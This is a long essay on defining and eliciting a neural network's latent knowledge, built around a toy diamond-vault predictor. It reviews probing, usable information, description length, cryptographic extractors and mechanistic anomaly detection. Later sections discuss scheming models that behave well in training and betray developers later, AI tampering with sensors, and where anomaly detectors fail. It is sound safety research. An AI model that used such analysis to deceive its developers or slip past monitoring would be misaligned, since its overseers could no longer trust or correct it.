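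These results have limits. The method finds directions by their effect on words, so their control over what the model reports is less surprising than their control over its reasoning. It covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single token (a word or piece of a word). Many swaps also failed, including 116 of 192 in a test where one swapped concept had to serve several questions. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) uses the same kind of lens and gives some support to decodability. It found that whether a linear decoder can get from a subject to a related fact depends substantially on how readily the subject activates the answer in the model, even under a neutral prompt, which is a property of the model more than of the decoder.

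### Hard cases for the combined definition

Suppose a version of predictor A computes the tampering twice, as T1 and T2, and forecasts a diamond if D, T1 or T2 is 1. Erasing either copy alone doesn't change the forecast, because the other copy still has the same value. If we test each copy separately, we will wrongly conclude that the predictor doesn't use the tampering. Erasing both shows that it does, but with 20 candidate features there are over a million sets to try. Real networks do have redundant copies. Elazar and colleagues needed 18 rounds of probing and removal before probes could no longer find the starts of phrases in BERT. Removing everything that might be a copy brings back the problem of collateral damage.

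A probe may also pick up information that the model uses for something else. A probe for tense, for example, might rely on the identity of certain verbs, which the model needs for many purposes. Erasing the probe's directions would then hurt the model's performance even if the model made no use of tense. Swap tests handle this better because they check whether changing the representation has the effect that changing the fact would have. But they require us to know what that effect would be, which is easy for a question about an ant's legs and much harder for a predictor that reasons about a vault in ways nobody understands.

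The most important difficulty for elicitation is knowledge that the model doesn't use on the input in question. If a model must use a fact on this input to know it, A doesn't know that the diamond is gone when both actuators fire, because its forecast doesn't depend on D in that case. Christiano's condition gives the same result. It is more natural to require only that the model uses the same representation on other inputs. A passes this test, since it would forecast an empty pedestal if we changed D to 0 when only one actuator fired. This reading is better for a developer, who most needs the answer when the fake is perfect. But it also allows the representation to be wrong on this input, and a wrong representation is closer to a belief than to knowledge.

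We then have to decide which other inputs and outputs count. If a reporter's answers are among the outputs, any fact the reporter learns to decode counts as used. A linear reporter attached to B could decode the tampering and answer correctly, even though B's forecasts would be unchanged. We can prevent this by testing for use in the predictor before attaching the reporter. But the result for B would still depend on whether we replaced its total of 2 with 1 or 0.

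## Knowledge as what can be extracted at a given cost

A probe that is too weak misses facts a network uses, while one that is too strong works out the answer itself. We can avoid having to find the right strength by treating knowledge as a matter of degree and saying that a network knows a fact to the degree that the fact is easy to extract. The question "Does the predictor know that the diamond is gone?" is then incomplete until we specify how much effort extraction may take. Researchers have formalized this idea in several ways, which differ mainly in what they count as effort.

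### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to an observer who can't decrypt them. They therefore limit the observer to a fixed set of predictors, which they call a predictive family, V. Each predictor takes an observation X, or no observation, and gives a probability to every possible value of Y. The observer must always be able to ignore X.

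A predictor that gives probability p to the true value pays a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that the family can achieve, or get arbitrarily close to, when it sees X. H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals mutual information.

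In the vault, an observer without any data has a log loss of 1 bit when predicting D, whether the diamond stays in place. Let V be logistic regression, the kind of linear probe described earlier. Its best prediction from the inputs a1 and a2 is 50% in every row, which also gives a loss of 1 bit, so the inputs contain 0 bits of information about D that is usable by V.

A linear probe can get three of the four rows right and still have a higher average penalty than guessing. Suppose its total is −1 when neither actuator fires and 1 when either fires alone. The total must then be 3 when both fire, so the probe is 95% confident that the diamond is safe in the row where the diamond is gone. Its average penalty is 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. If we add to the family a predictor that computes whether exactly one actuator fires (XOR), the penalty falls to zero and the usable information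 rises to 1 bit.

| Activations | Usable information about D, logistic regression | The same, if the family can also test for "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs a1 and a2, in A or B | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| D and T, in A | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The total inside B's unit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The output C, in A or B | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |

Logistic regression can extract more information about the diamond from A's middle layer than from A's inputs. Such a gain is impossible under either mutual information or the theory of interpreted systems. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which makes a message more informative to any reader who couldn't have decrypted it. They argue that neural networks do something similar by turning pixels into features that a simple classifier can use.

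Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. If the log-probabilities are bounded and the family of predictors is not too complex, the bound on the estimate's error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so making the bound ten times tighter takes about 100 times as many examples. However, the examples need correct answers, which a developer doesn't have for the cases that matter most.

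*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative" and also describes a version for single cases, which can be negative. In the vault, an observer who sees only that the camera shows a diamond lowers their estimate of the chance of theft from one in two to one in three. When both actuators fire, the output therefore carries −0.58 bits about the diamond, and the observer would have done better to ignore it. A's middle layer carries 1 bit in every row, including this one.

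### Counting the size of the probe

Choosing a family V limits the observer but treats every probe in V alike, whether it is a simple rule or a table of thousands of memorised labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) also accounts for the probe's complexity. In its setup, Alice has a network's activations for many words and the correct label for each, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She could train a probe, send it to him, and then send whatever he needs to correct its predictions. The code length is the number of bits for the probe plus the number for the corrections.

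"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" measures the description length of labels, given a model's representations, in two ways. The variational code counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and weights that need little precision take fewer bits. In the online code, Alice sends Bob only the labels. She sends the first 0.1% without a model, both train identical probes on those, and she uses her probe to send the next portion in fewer bits. They retrain as more labels arrive. The code is short if the probe learns from few labels.

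Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real part-of-speech labels with random ones on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Code lengths are in kilobits and were computed with the variational code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
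| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

Sending the labels without a model would take about 5,100 kilobits. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels, but the real labels have a shorter code. On layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 percentage points, but the code for the random labels is more than five times as long as the code for the real ones. The online code gives similar results, with 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones on layer 1. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a probe size that separated the two tasks, whereas code length was stable across ten settings.

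For elicitation, the difficulty is that Alice sends the probe only once, however many runs it labels. Suppose it takes 10 bits to describe a probe that reads D from A's middle layer and 100 bits to describe one that works D out from B's total. Over 20 runs of the vault, the labels take only 20 bits, so only the first probe is worth sending. Over a million runs, either probe replaces a million bits of labels with at most 100 bits, so A and B look almost the same. Code length also ignores running time. A very short program can factor any large number by trying every possible divisor, but it could take impractically long to finish.

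### Knowledge extractors in cryptography

Cryptographers often need one party to prove that it knows a secret without revealing it, so they had to define what it means for a machine to know something. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea of a proof of knowledge but gave no formal definition. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, proposed one because they thought the definitions then in common use were inadequate. A machine, called the prover, knows a secret if an efficient program with access to the prover, called the knowledge extractor, can output the secret. The extractor treats the prover as an oracle, sending it messages and reading the replies without looking inside.

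In one simple kind of protocol, the secret is a number x. The prover picks a random number r and commits to it, receives a challenge c, and must reply with r + c·x. (Real protocols do this arithmetic with remainders.) The verifier has scrambled versions of r and x that let it check the reply but not work out either number. A single reply reveals nothing about x because r is random. But an extractor can rerun the prover from the point where it committed to r, with a different challenge. If the reply is 13 when c is 2 and 23 when c is 4, subtracting gives 2x = 10, so x is 5. A prover that can answer most challenges must therefore contain x in some form.

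Bellare and Goldreich also deal with provers that convince the verifier only some of the time. They require the extractor always to succeed, with an average running time inversely proportional to the prover's chance of convincing the verifier, up to a factor polynomial in the problem size. If the prover succeeds one time in 100, extraction may take 100 times as long as from a prover that always succeeds. In some protocols, a prover with no knowledge can convince the verifier half the time, so they also define a "knowledge error" and count only success beyond it as evidence of knowledge.

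A developer can rerun a network from the same state, as the extractor reruns the prover, and can also read its activations. The analogy is weaker in other respects. In the most important cryptographic applications, an efficient program can check whether a proposed secret is correct, but nobody can check whether the diamond is there. The secret in those applications is also hard to compute without the prover, so an extractor that finds it must have got it from the prover. In the vault, however, an extractor can deduce the theft from the two input bits without using either predictor.

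In cryptography, "efficient" means that running time grows no faster than some polynomial as the problem gets larger. This definition doesn't set a limit for one network of fixed size. Cryptographers also have some choice in how they limit running time. In *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, Goldreich replaced the limit on average running time with a seemingly more demanding limit on every run.

### What the information is for

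Elga and Rayo (2019) argue in *Fragmentation and information access* that it isn't enough to list the information someone has, because the same information can be available for one purpose and not for another. In the early 1980s, hackers prized phone books sorted by number because they could quickly look up who had a given number. An ordinary phone book, sorted by name, contains the same listings, but they would have had to read hundreds of pages to find the number.

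People's memories work like this too. In one of Elga and Rayo's examples, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she lives in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. Similarly, most people know how to spell "dreamt" but find it hard to say whether any English word ends in "mt".

Elga and Rayo represent a state of mind as an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, which is a choice the agent might face, with the information the agent can immediately use in that condition. This information may be false. The rows should be fine enough to account for most of what the agent would do, but coarse enough that the table is a systematic description rather than a list of separate reactions. The later *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives each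 condition its own set of degrees of confidence, so that obvious logical consequences become available as the agent's attention shifts.

This is a natural way to describe a language model that answers a question correctly in one phrasing and wrongly in another. It suits a probe less well, because a developer who reads D from A's activations hasn't presented A with a choice. A only forecasts what the camera will show, so its access table would have no row in which it uses D = 0 to report that the diamond is gone.

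Elga and Rayo also reject the rule that an agent believes something if the information is accessible in at least one row. They describe a witness who confidently both picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups and helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. Under the rule, she would believe both that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't. Elga and Rayo prefer to say that someone believes a claim if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people normally associate with believing it. By that standard, extracting a claim from a model by one method would not establish that the model believes it.

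Others question whether fragments explain limited access. Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) agrees that a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate has a problem of access rather than ignorance. He thinks models of divided minds are promising but calls them "a crude simplification". *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts Elga and Rayo's account with one based on how thinkers process their representations. The processing account is closer to the idea of cost, since two agents may hold the same representation but differ in how much processing they can do on it.

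### Definitions for language models

*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit from implicit knowledge. A model's explicit knowledge consists of the questions it answers correctly with high enough probability when it generates text within a fixed computing budget. Its implicit knowledge consists of the questions that some algorithm can answer within a fixed budget, given access to the probabilities the model assigns to text. For example, an algorithm can judge a statement by checking whether the model finds it more probable after "The following statement is true" than after "The following statement is false".

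Direct access to a model's probabilities matters because estimating them by sampling takes a great deal of computation. If a model gives each word of a 20-word sentence a probability of one half, the whole sentence has a probability of about one in a million, so it would take about a million samples to see it once. An algorithm that can read the probabilities needs only one pass over the sentence. Hongler and colleagues also note that a model may give correct solutions a higher probability than incorrect ones, yet fail to produce a correct solution.

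However, the vault predictors A and B give the same output for every input, so under this definition they have the same implicit knowledge. The definition also counts the answer to any question that an algorithm can answer without the model as the model's implicit knowledge. For example, if an algorithm ignores the model and multiplies two large numbers, the model implicitly knows their product under this definition.

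In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) used sampling to test whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct knew the codes that a medical vocabulary assigns to its terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They counted a code as latent knowledge if at least one of 50 sampled answers was correct. They then trained the model on 800 pairs of terms and codes. After 20 rounds, it had learned 98.4% of the codes that met this criterion and 69.7% of the others. Codes that met it took an average of 2.9 rounds to learn, against 11.4 for the rest. The criterion still predicted learning after the researchers allowed for how often the terms and codes appear in medical papers, so it detects something real about the model.

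Defining latent knowledge as giving the right answer at least once in 50 samples is fragile. A model with a 1% chance of giving the right code each time would pass about 39% of the time, so two runs of the same test would disagree nearly half the time. With 1,000 samples, the model would almost certainly pass. The criterion also needs questions whose answers are hard to guess. If we ask 50 times whether the diamond is in place and the model answers at random, it will almost certainly say both "yes" and "no" at least once, so it would count as having latent knowledge of whichever is true.

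### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not state

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) measures a model's knowledge by how it ranks many answers, not by a single answer. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and defines the model's degree of knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This fraction depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method ranks answers better than every external method by a clear margin.

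They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the correct one if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct. The internal method was a linear probe on the model's activations after it had read the question and a candidate answer. The external methods were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true.

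One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. Generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

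Across the three models, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, and was statistically significant for every combination of model and question type. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when the correct answer was also required to have a generation probability below 1%.

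These results show that the models contain useful information about the answers, but the 40% probably overstates how much is hidden. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions but did not train any of the external methods. They also compared the probe with only three external methods, while their definition requires it to beat every external method. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked much better than the other two, and a more elaborate method might close more of the gap. The 9% also needs comparing with chance, because ranking five candidates at random would put the correct one first a fifth of the time. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the consistent difference in average scores.

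The hidden knowledge in this experiment is also the ability to recognize a correct answer rather than recall it. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to samples that lacked it, but a developer who didn't know the answer couldn't do that. This limitation matters less for the diamond, because "yes" and "no" are the only candidates.

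### Setting the budget

Instead of choosing one budget, we can report how much of a fact an extractor recovers at each budget. This shows that A's knowledge of the theft is easier to extract than B's, since a weighted sum will read it from A but not from B. But it doesn't settle whether a reporter attached to B has failed when it answers that the diamond is safe.

A solution to ELK must take about as much computation to train and run as the original model, so we could say that a predictor knows whatever a reporter using a similar amount of computation can extract from it. This limit is tiny for predictor B. For a predictor that performs billions of operations on each forecast, it is so high that we would count as knowledge many conclusions the predictor never came close to drawing. A much lower limit, such as allowing only a linear probe, would exclude facts that the predictor stores in a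 more complicated form and uses all the time.

Whether a fact is easy to extract can also depend on how difficulty is measured. For example, a short program can factor any integer, but known programs are slow on large ones. With the variational code, the number of bits needed to describe a probe depends on which weights Alice and Bob agree beforehand to treat as likely. If they expect tests for "exactly one", a probe that reads the diamond from B takes few bits to describe.

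### Subtracting what the extractor brings

Gekhman and colleagues do not train the probe on the facts they test it on. This prevents it from memorising the answers, but a probe could still learn the rule "exactly one of two" from some vaults and apply it to B's total in a new one.

Another approach is to measure what the activations add to the network's inputs for the same observer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes such a measure, the usable information that one variable carries beyond another, and notes that the result depends on the observer as well as the representation. With logistic regression as the observer, A's middle layer adds 1 bit about the diamond to the inputs and B's total adds nothing, as most people would expect.

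But the measure fails for tampering (T). Logistic regression can detect tampering from the inputs, so neither predictor's activations add anything, even though A computes T and uses it for its forecast. Subtracting what the extractor could do alone also removes anything the network computed that the extractor can easily compute itself. The cruder comparison, without the subtraction, gives 0.81 bits about tampering for both A and B.

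### Cheap extraction and use

Suppose a version of predictor A computes D and T but forecasts C directly as "a1 or a2". A linear probe can still read D at almost no cost, but the predictor's outputs don't depend on D. The same thing happened in the networks that kept information about verb tense even though it could not help with their task. On the cost view, this predictor knows where the diamond is. Someone who thinks a model knows only what it uses will disagree, but a developer might still be glad to have the answer.

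The reverse case, in which a probe misses information that the predictor uses, is more worrying. Suppose the predictor also receives a random bit k. Instead of D, it stores k and a second bit that is 1 when exactly one of D and k is 1. Just before the output, it combines the two stored bits to recover D and uses D in its forecast. Logistic regression on the stored bits finds 0 bits of usable information about the diamond.

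We could try to measure extraction cost relative to the network by letting V contain whatever the network's remaining layers could compute. The hidden bit then becomes easy to extract, since the network needs only one step to recover it. But D in predictor B also becomes easy to extract if we add another layer after the total, because that layer could test whether the total is exactly 1, even if its actual weights don't.

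## Knowledge as part of the explanation of a model's predictions

Another way to decide what a model knows is to find out why it made its prediction. Suppose a model predicts a picture of a diamond because it has calculated that someone will put a fake on the pedestal. It seems natural to say that the model knows about the fake, however it encodes that fact. Christiano proposed a test along these lines called mechanistic anomaly detection, which became ARC's main approach. Developers explain why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond on data they trust, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its prediction on a new input.

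### The normal reason for a safe-looking diamond

Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation of why the model predicts diamonds, one that starts from the finished weights and the inputs and shows how they produce the forecasts. Saying that training rewarded accurate forecasts is not enough, because that is true of any well-trained predictor, whatever it computes. A mechanistic explanation has to account for why the model predicts millions of pixels that form an image of a diamond, why the predicted views from several cameras agree, and why the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. Different predictors will need different explanations, since one might treat objects as basic things that last, while another might simulate photons bouncing off atoms.

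In one of Christiano's examples, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the picture stays the same. Normally, the picture stays the same because the light in each frame reflects off an arrangement of atoms that has hardly changed. The swap changes the arrangement, so this explanation fails. It would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the robber would have caused a huge disturbance, engineered to leave the same arrangement.

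This implicitly defines knowledge. A model knows about the tampering if the tampering is needed to explain its prediction. Developers need trusted cases and a way of explaining the model's behaviour on them. They don't need to find the activations that represent the theft or have correctly labelled examples of thefts.

### The two predictors

Suppose the developers trust the vault runs in which exactly one actuator fires. In those runs, predictor A computes D = 1 and T = 0, and forecasts a diamond because D is 1. When both actuators fire, D is 0, and A forecasts a diamond because T is 1. The explanation from the trusted runs doesn't cover this second reason, so the test flags the run and A counts as knowing about the tampering.

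Predictor B forecasts a diamond in the trusted runs because at least one actuator fires, which brings B's total to 1 or more. The same explanation covers the run in which both fire, so the test doesn't flag that run, and B counts as not knowing.

Most people would probably agree with both results. The definition also avoids a problem with Christiano's earlier condition, under which a model knows a fact only if its behavior depends on that fact. A makes the same forecast whether the diamond is safe or the camera is showing a fake, but it reaches that forecast differently in each case.

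However, a flag shows only that the forecast has an unusual reason, so a developer would still need to investigate whether that reason is a theft.

The result also depends on the trusted data. If the developers had unknowingly included many runs with both actuators firing, T would be part of the normal explanation and the test would not flag A, although A's weights and activations would be the same. The test would also miss the version of A that computes D and T but forecasts the picture directly from the two input bits, because the tampering plays no part in explaining that forecast.

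### Heuristic arguments

Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove from a complicated predictor's weights that a diamond present now will probably be there a moment later. ARC instead wants a heuristic argument, which is a reasoned estimate that further evidence can overturn. The argument rests on a presumption of independence, meaning we treat two quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a relation between them, and then revise the estimate.

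Predictor B is a small example. In the trusted runs, each actuator fires half the time. If we assume that the two are independent, the chance that neither fires is ½ × ½ = ¼, so we estimate that B predicts a diamond 75% of the time. In fact it always does, because exactly one actuator fires in every trusted run. The two bits therefore have a covariance of −¼. Adding this to ¼ gives a zero chance that neither fires, which raises the estimate to 100%.

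In a large network, the argument would have to follow such relations through many layers. In 2022, ARC was working on a special case in which tracking how activations vary together accurately predicts how much the model's output varies on the training data.

The example shows that it is difficult to define when an explanation covers a new input. The revised argument relies on a relation between the actuators that fails when both fire. If a new input has to satisfy every part of the argument, the test will flag B after all. Christiano wants to detect unusual handling of an input rather than unusual inputs, which suggests leaving out facts about the input data. A formal definition would need a way to separate those facts from facts about the model.

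### Explanations with many parts

A real network's behaviour will have many explanations, and the trusted data may contain unnoticed tampering. Christiano therefore suggests choosing a small fraction ε that is larger than the share of trusted cases with bad explanations. The developers then consider every subset of the explanation's parts that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour. If even one of these subsets fails to account for a new forecast, they treat the forecast as suspicious.

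For example, suppose 1,000 trusted forecasts of a diamond by predictor A include one unnoticed case of tampering, and ε is 1%. D alone accounts for 99.9% of the forecasts, so the developers may leave T out. D doesn't account for a new case of tampering, so the test flags it. If ε were 0.05%, D alone would not be enough. Every permitted selection would include T, and the test would not flag the new case.

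A large ε causes false alarms. Suppose a predictor has 200 harmless mechanisms for arriving at a picture of a diamond, each responsible for 0.5% of the trusted forecasts. If ε is 1%, the developers may leave any one of them out of the explanation, so every ordinary forecast looks suspicious. In this simple setting, ε has to be larger than the share of tampering but smaller than the share of the rarest harmless mechanism. Christiano gives a similar example with a billion mechanisms. He thinks such false alarms are manageable, for example by asking the AI for plans that work for a more typical mixture of reasons.

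The result for B depends on how we divide its explanation into parts. "The total is exactly 1, so the output is 1" explains every trusted forecast but not the run in which both actuators fire. If we may select that statement, the test flags B, which then counts as knowing about the tampering. Christiano recognised that if developers can cherry-pick cases, some selection will always exclude the new one. He wants the parts to resemble terms in a sum. B's total has two terms, a1 and a2. Explaining the trusted runs requires both, and either one is enough to explain the forecast when both actuators fire, so the test doesn't flag B. This restriction is reasonable, but the definition now depends on it, much as decoding depends on which probes we allow.

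### Does the plan merely define knowledge?

Ramana Kumar's complaint that the plan was unfalsifiable rested on his suggestion, in the comments on Christiano's post, that the plan simply defines knowledge. Under this definition, the predictor knows P if some mechanistic explanation of its outputs starts from P in its model of the world. Developers could then declare ELK solved, because they can search for such explanations and compare them.

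Christiano replied that ARC might not find a suitable notion of explanation, a way to check whether an explanation applies to an input, or an efficient way to find explanations. He also said that the plan depends on a "fuzzier philosophical claim", namely that a model is unaware of anything unusual about an input if every small heuristic argument that explains its behaviour in training also covers that input.

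This claim is weaker than Kumar's definition because it gives a condition only for when a model does not know something. A clear case of knowledge that no small argument detects would refute it. Christiano also proposed testing a finished method on models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. But it would be circular to adopt the claim as a definition and then cite the method's success by that definition as evidence that the method detects knowledge. Anyone who thinks B knows about the tampering already has a possible counterexample to the claim.

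Kumar's other objection was that an explanation of the predictor may not match what is happening in the world. On the training data, a group of circuits might behave as if objects persist without tracking objects. The same circuits might then explain why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond after a theft. Christiano answered that this is harmless if another explanation fits the training data but not the theft. He doubted there could be a case where every explanation fits both, and asked for a concrete example.

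B is a very small example of what Kumar describes, provided we accept the restriction on parts. The explanation of B's predictions covers the theft because it has nothing to do with diamonds. Christiano could fairly reply that B doesn't know about the theft, so no method could elicit that knowledge from it. He could add that a four-row table lacks the detailed regularities that make an explanation of real video so specific. But a developer using B would get no warning, and a developer using a large predictor would have to establish separately that it isn't taking a similar shortcut.

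### Unusual reasons that are harmless

Christiano considers false alarms about new but harmless behaviour a more serious problem. A diamond can look safe because nobody tries to steal it, because the AI stops a thief, or because someone tampers with the sensors. If the training data contains no attempted thefts, the test may flag a clever defence as readily as tampering.

He suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On the training data, they agree because both depend on whether the diamond is there. For a new input, the developers look for a selection of parts that explains each sensor's reading separately but as little as possible of the agreement between them. If the AI has stopped a thief, any explanation of the readings has to include the defence that kept the diamond safe. The normal link from the diamond to both sensors then explains why they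 agree. If a thief has tampered with both sensors, the developers can explain each reading by the tampering and leave out the link that makes the tampered readings agree. The agreement remains unexplained, so the test flags the theft but not the defence.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher doubts that anyone can draw this line in general. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault, but the training data contains nothing like this. The researcher suspects that even a drilling machine somewhat different from those in training might set off a false alarm. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger cases.

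The researcher also describes a later ARC proposal based on the fragility of tampering. If we remove half of the actions an AI takes to defend the diamond, the cameras may show an empty vault, but they will still agree with each other. If we remove half of the actions it takes to tamper with the cameras, one may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal, so an inconsistent picture would be a sign of tampering. But a plan with 30 actions has over a billion subsets, so developers would need a good way to search them. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and removing part of that plan might not produce an inconsistent picture. Finally, an honest AI might protect every camera from a robber. If we remove half of its defences, the robber can tamper with half of the cameras, and the honest AI appears to have done it.

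### Deceptive models

Christiano hoped that the test would also catch a model that behaves well in training and betrays its developers later. Vikrant Varma pointed out that such a model's deceptive reasoning would already influence its outputs in training, and so would be part of the normal explanation. Christiano replied that because the model always decides to tell the truth in training, developers could replace that decision in the explanation with a fixed "tell the truth" and still explain all the trusted behaviour. The simplified explanation would not account for a later lie, so the test would flag the lie.

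The former ARC researcher objects that, on a broader description, a scheming model does everything for the same reason: to gain power in the long run. Betrayal would then have the usual explanation. It would be even less unusual if the model also did small harmful things in training that nobody noticed. Christiano's reply works if explanations have to include the separate decision about honesty. A broader explanation would hide the difference, which is another reason the definition needs rules about how detailed an explanation should be.

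### Tests on quirky language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simpler detectors on two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained to answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others. The trusted data contained easy questions with names linked to correct answers. The test data contained harder questions with new names of both kinds. A detector had to give higher anomaly scores to questions whose names were linked to the faulty rule.

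The measure of success was the chance that a random faulty-rule case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows results on some of the tasks for detectors trained only on trusted data.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
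| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked on every model and task. The best average across tasks was 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. Detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test data reached 0.936 and 0.791. Llama had learned to apply the faulty rule to city populations and sentiment, so a lack of unusual behaviour doesn't explain the poor results on those tasks. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors may help when the stakes are low but need to improve before high-stakes use.

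The most relevant results are for questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, because the model's output is then normal and only the reason for it is unusual. The best Mistral detector scored 0.926 on these questions and 0.964 on those where the answers differed. The corresponding Llama detector scored 0.806 and 0.766. So the detectors weren't just responding to wrong answers, but they may have been responding to the names. Johnston and colleagues suspected this of detectors in an earlier version of the task that had only two names, and detection on most tasks became harder when they added more.

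Most of these detectors measure how far a network's activations are from those on trusted data, rather than comparing explanations. In the vault, B's total is always 1 in the trusted runs and 2 when both actuators fire, so such a detector could flag B even though B's forecast has the same explanation. Other detectors come closer to Christiano's idea by estimating how much the model's answer depends on each of its attention heads. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, one of these scored 0.957 for Mistral, while the same kind of detector using activations scored 0.513. But overall, the detectors based on attention heads did no better than those using activations, and they only approximate an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

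### Whether a network has one explanation

The definition would be better supported if each network had one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that each network does. Its "ur-explanation" is the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Other explanations are faithful to the extent that they match the network's outputs and its activations at each layer. "At least one actuator fires" predicts A's output perfectly, but it isn't a faithful explanation of A because A computes D and T as intermediate steps.

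They argue that networks could hardly predict new cases so well unless their internal structure corresponded to something real. Similarly, an explanation that accurately predicts the activations at every layer is probably close to the network's own. This is a reasonable argument that some explanations are better than others, but it gives less support to the claim that there is only one. Two explanations could both fit the activations but divide the computation into different parts, and the result for B depends on that division.

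Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts, purposes and desired precision. At one extreme, a record of every calculation the network performs on an input completely explains its output, but it applies only to that input, so every new input would count as an anomaly. At the other extreme, an explanation as vague as "the network computes its output from its input" covers everything. Christiano's requirement that arguments be small rules out a record of every calculation for every trusted input, but it doesn't fix a level of detail between these extremes.

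They also warn that a network might use "alien concepts" that people can't understand. Such concepts would be a serious obstacle to interpreting the network but a smaller one for Christiano's test, because a computer could check whether an explanation covers a new input even if no one understood the explanation.

### Finding the explanations

Even with a satisfactory definition, developers would have to find the explanation and check it against each new input quickly enough for the test to be useful. Christiano asked whether an efficient check always exists when a computation can produce the same output by two different mechanisms. Predictor A is the simplest case because it outputs 1 if D or T is 1, and anyone can check which of them was 1.

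A harder example is a test for prime numbers. If n is prime, then for any whole number x, xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Most other numbers fail this test for some x, but a few, such as 561, pass it for every x. A number can pass because it is prime or by coincidence. A small change to the test distinguishes the two, and Christiano knew of no clear case in which an efficient check was impossible. But he could not show that one always exists, and it can be hard to find even when it does. For example, if someone scrambles the code of predictor A, an efficient check still exists, because unscrambling the code would reveal D and T, but developers may have no practical way to work out how to unscramble it.

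ARC has also studied an easier problem, where a slow, trusted model defines the right answer and a faster model might deviate from it. An anomaly is then any case where the fast model's answer differs, so nobody has to decide what counts as a normal reason. The former ARC researcher thinks even this problem is very difficult. For example, the slow model could play chess by searching every possible continuation, while the fast one uses a neural network. They might often choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine which parts of the network would correspond to which parts of the search.

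The researcher's biggest worry is that nobody knows what the algorithms ARC plans to create would look like. Formal explanations remain ARC's stated aim. In the vault example, we can apply the definition by hand because we wrote the predictors, but developers don't yet know what to compute to apply it to a trained network.

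## The case that no principled definition exists

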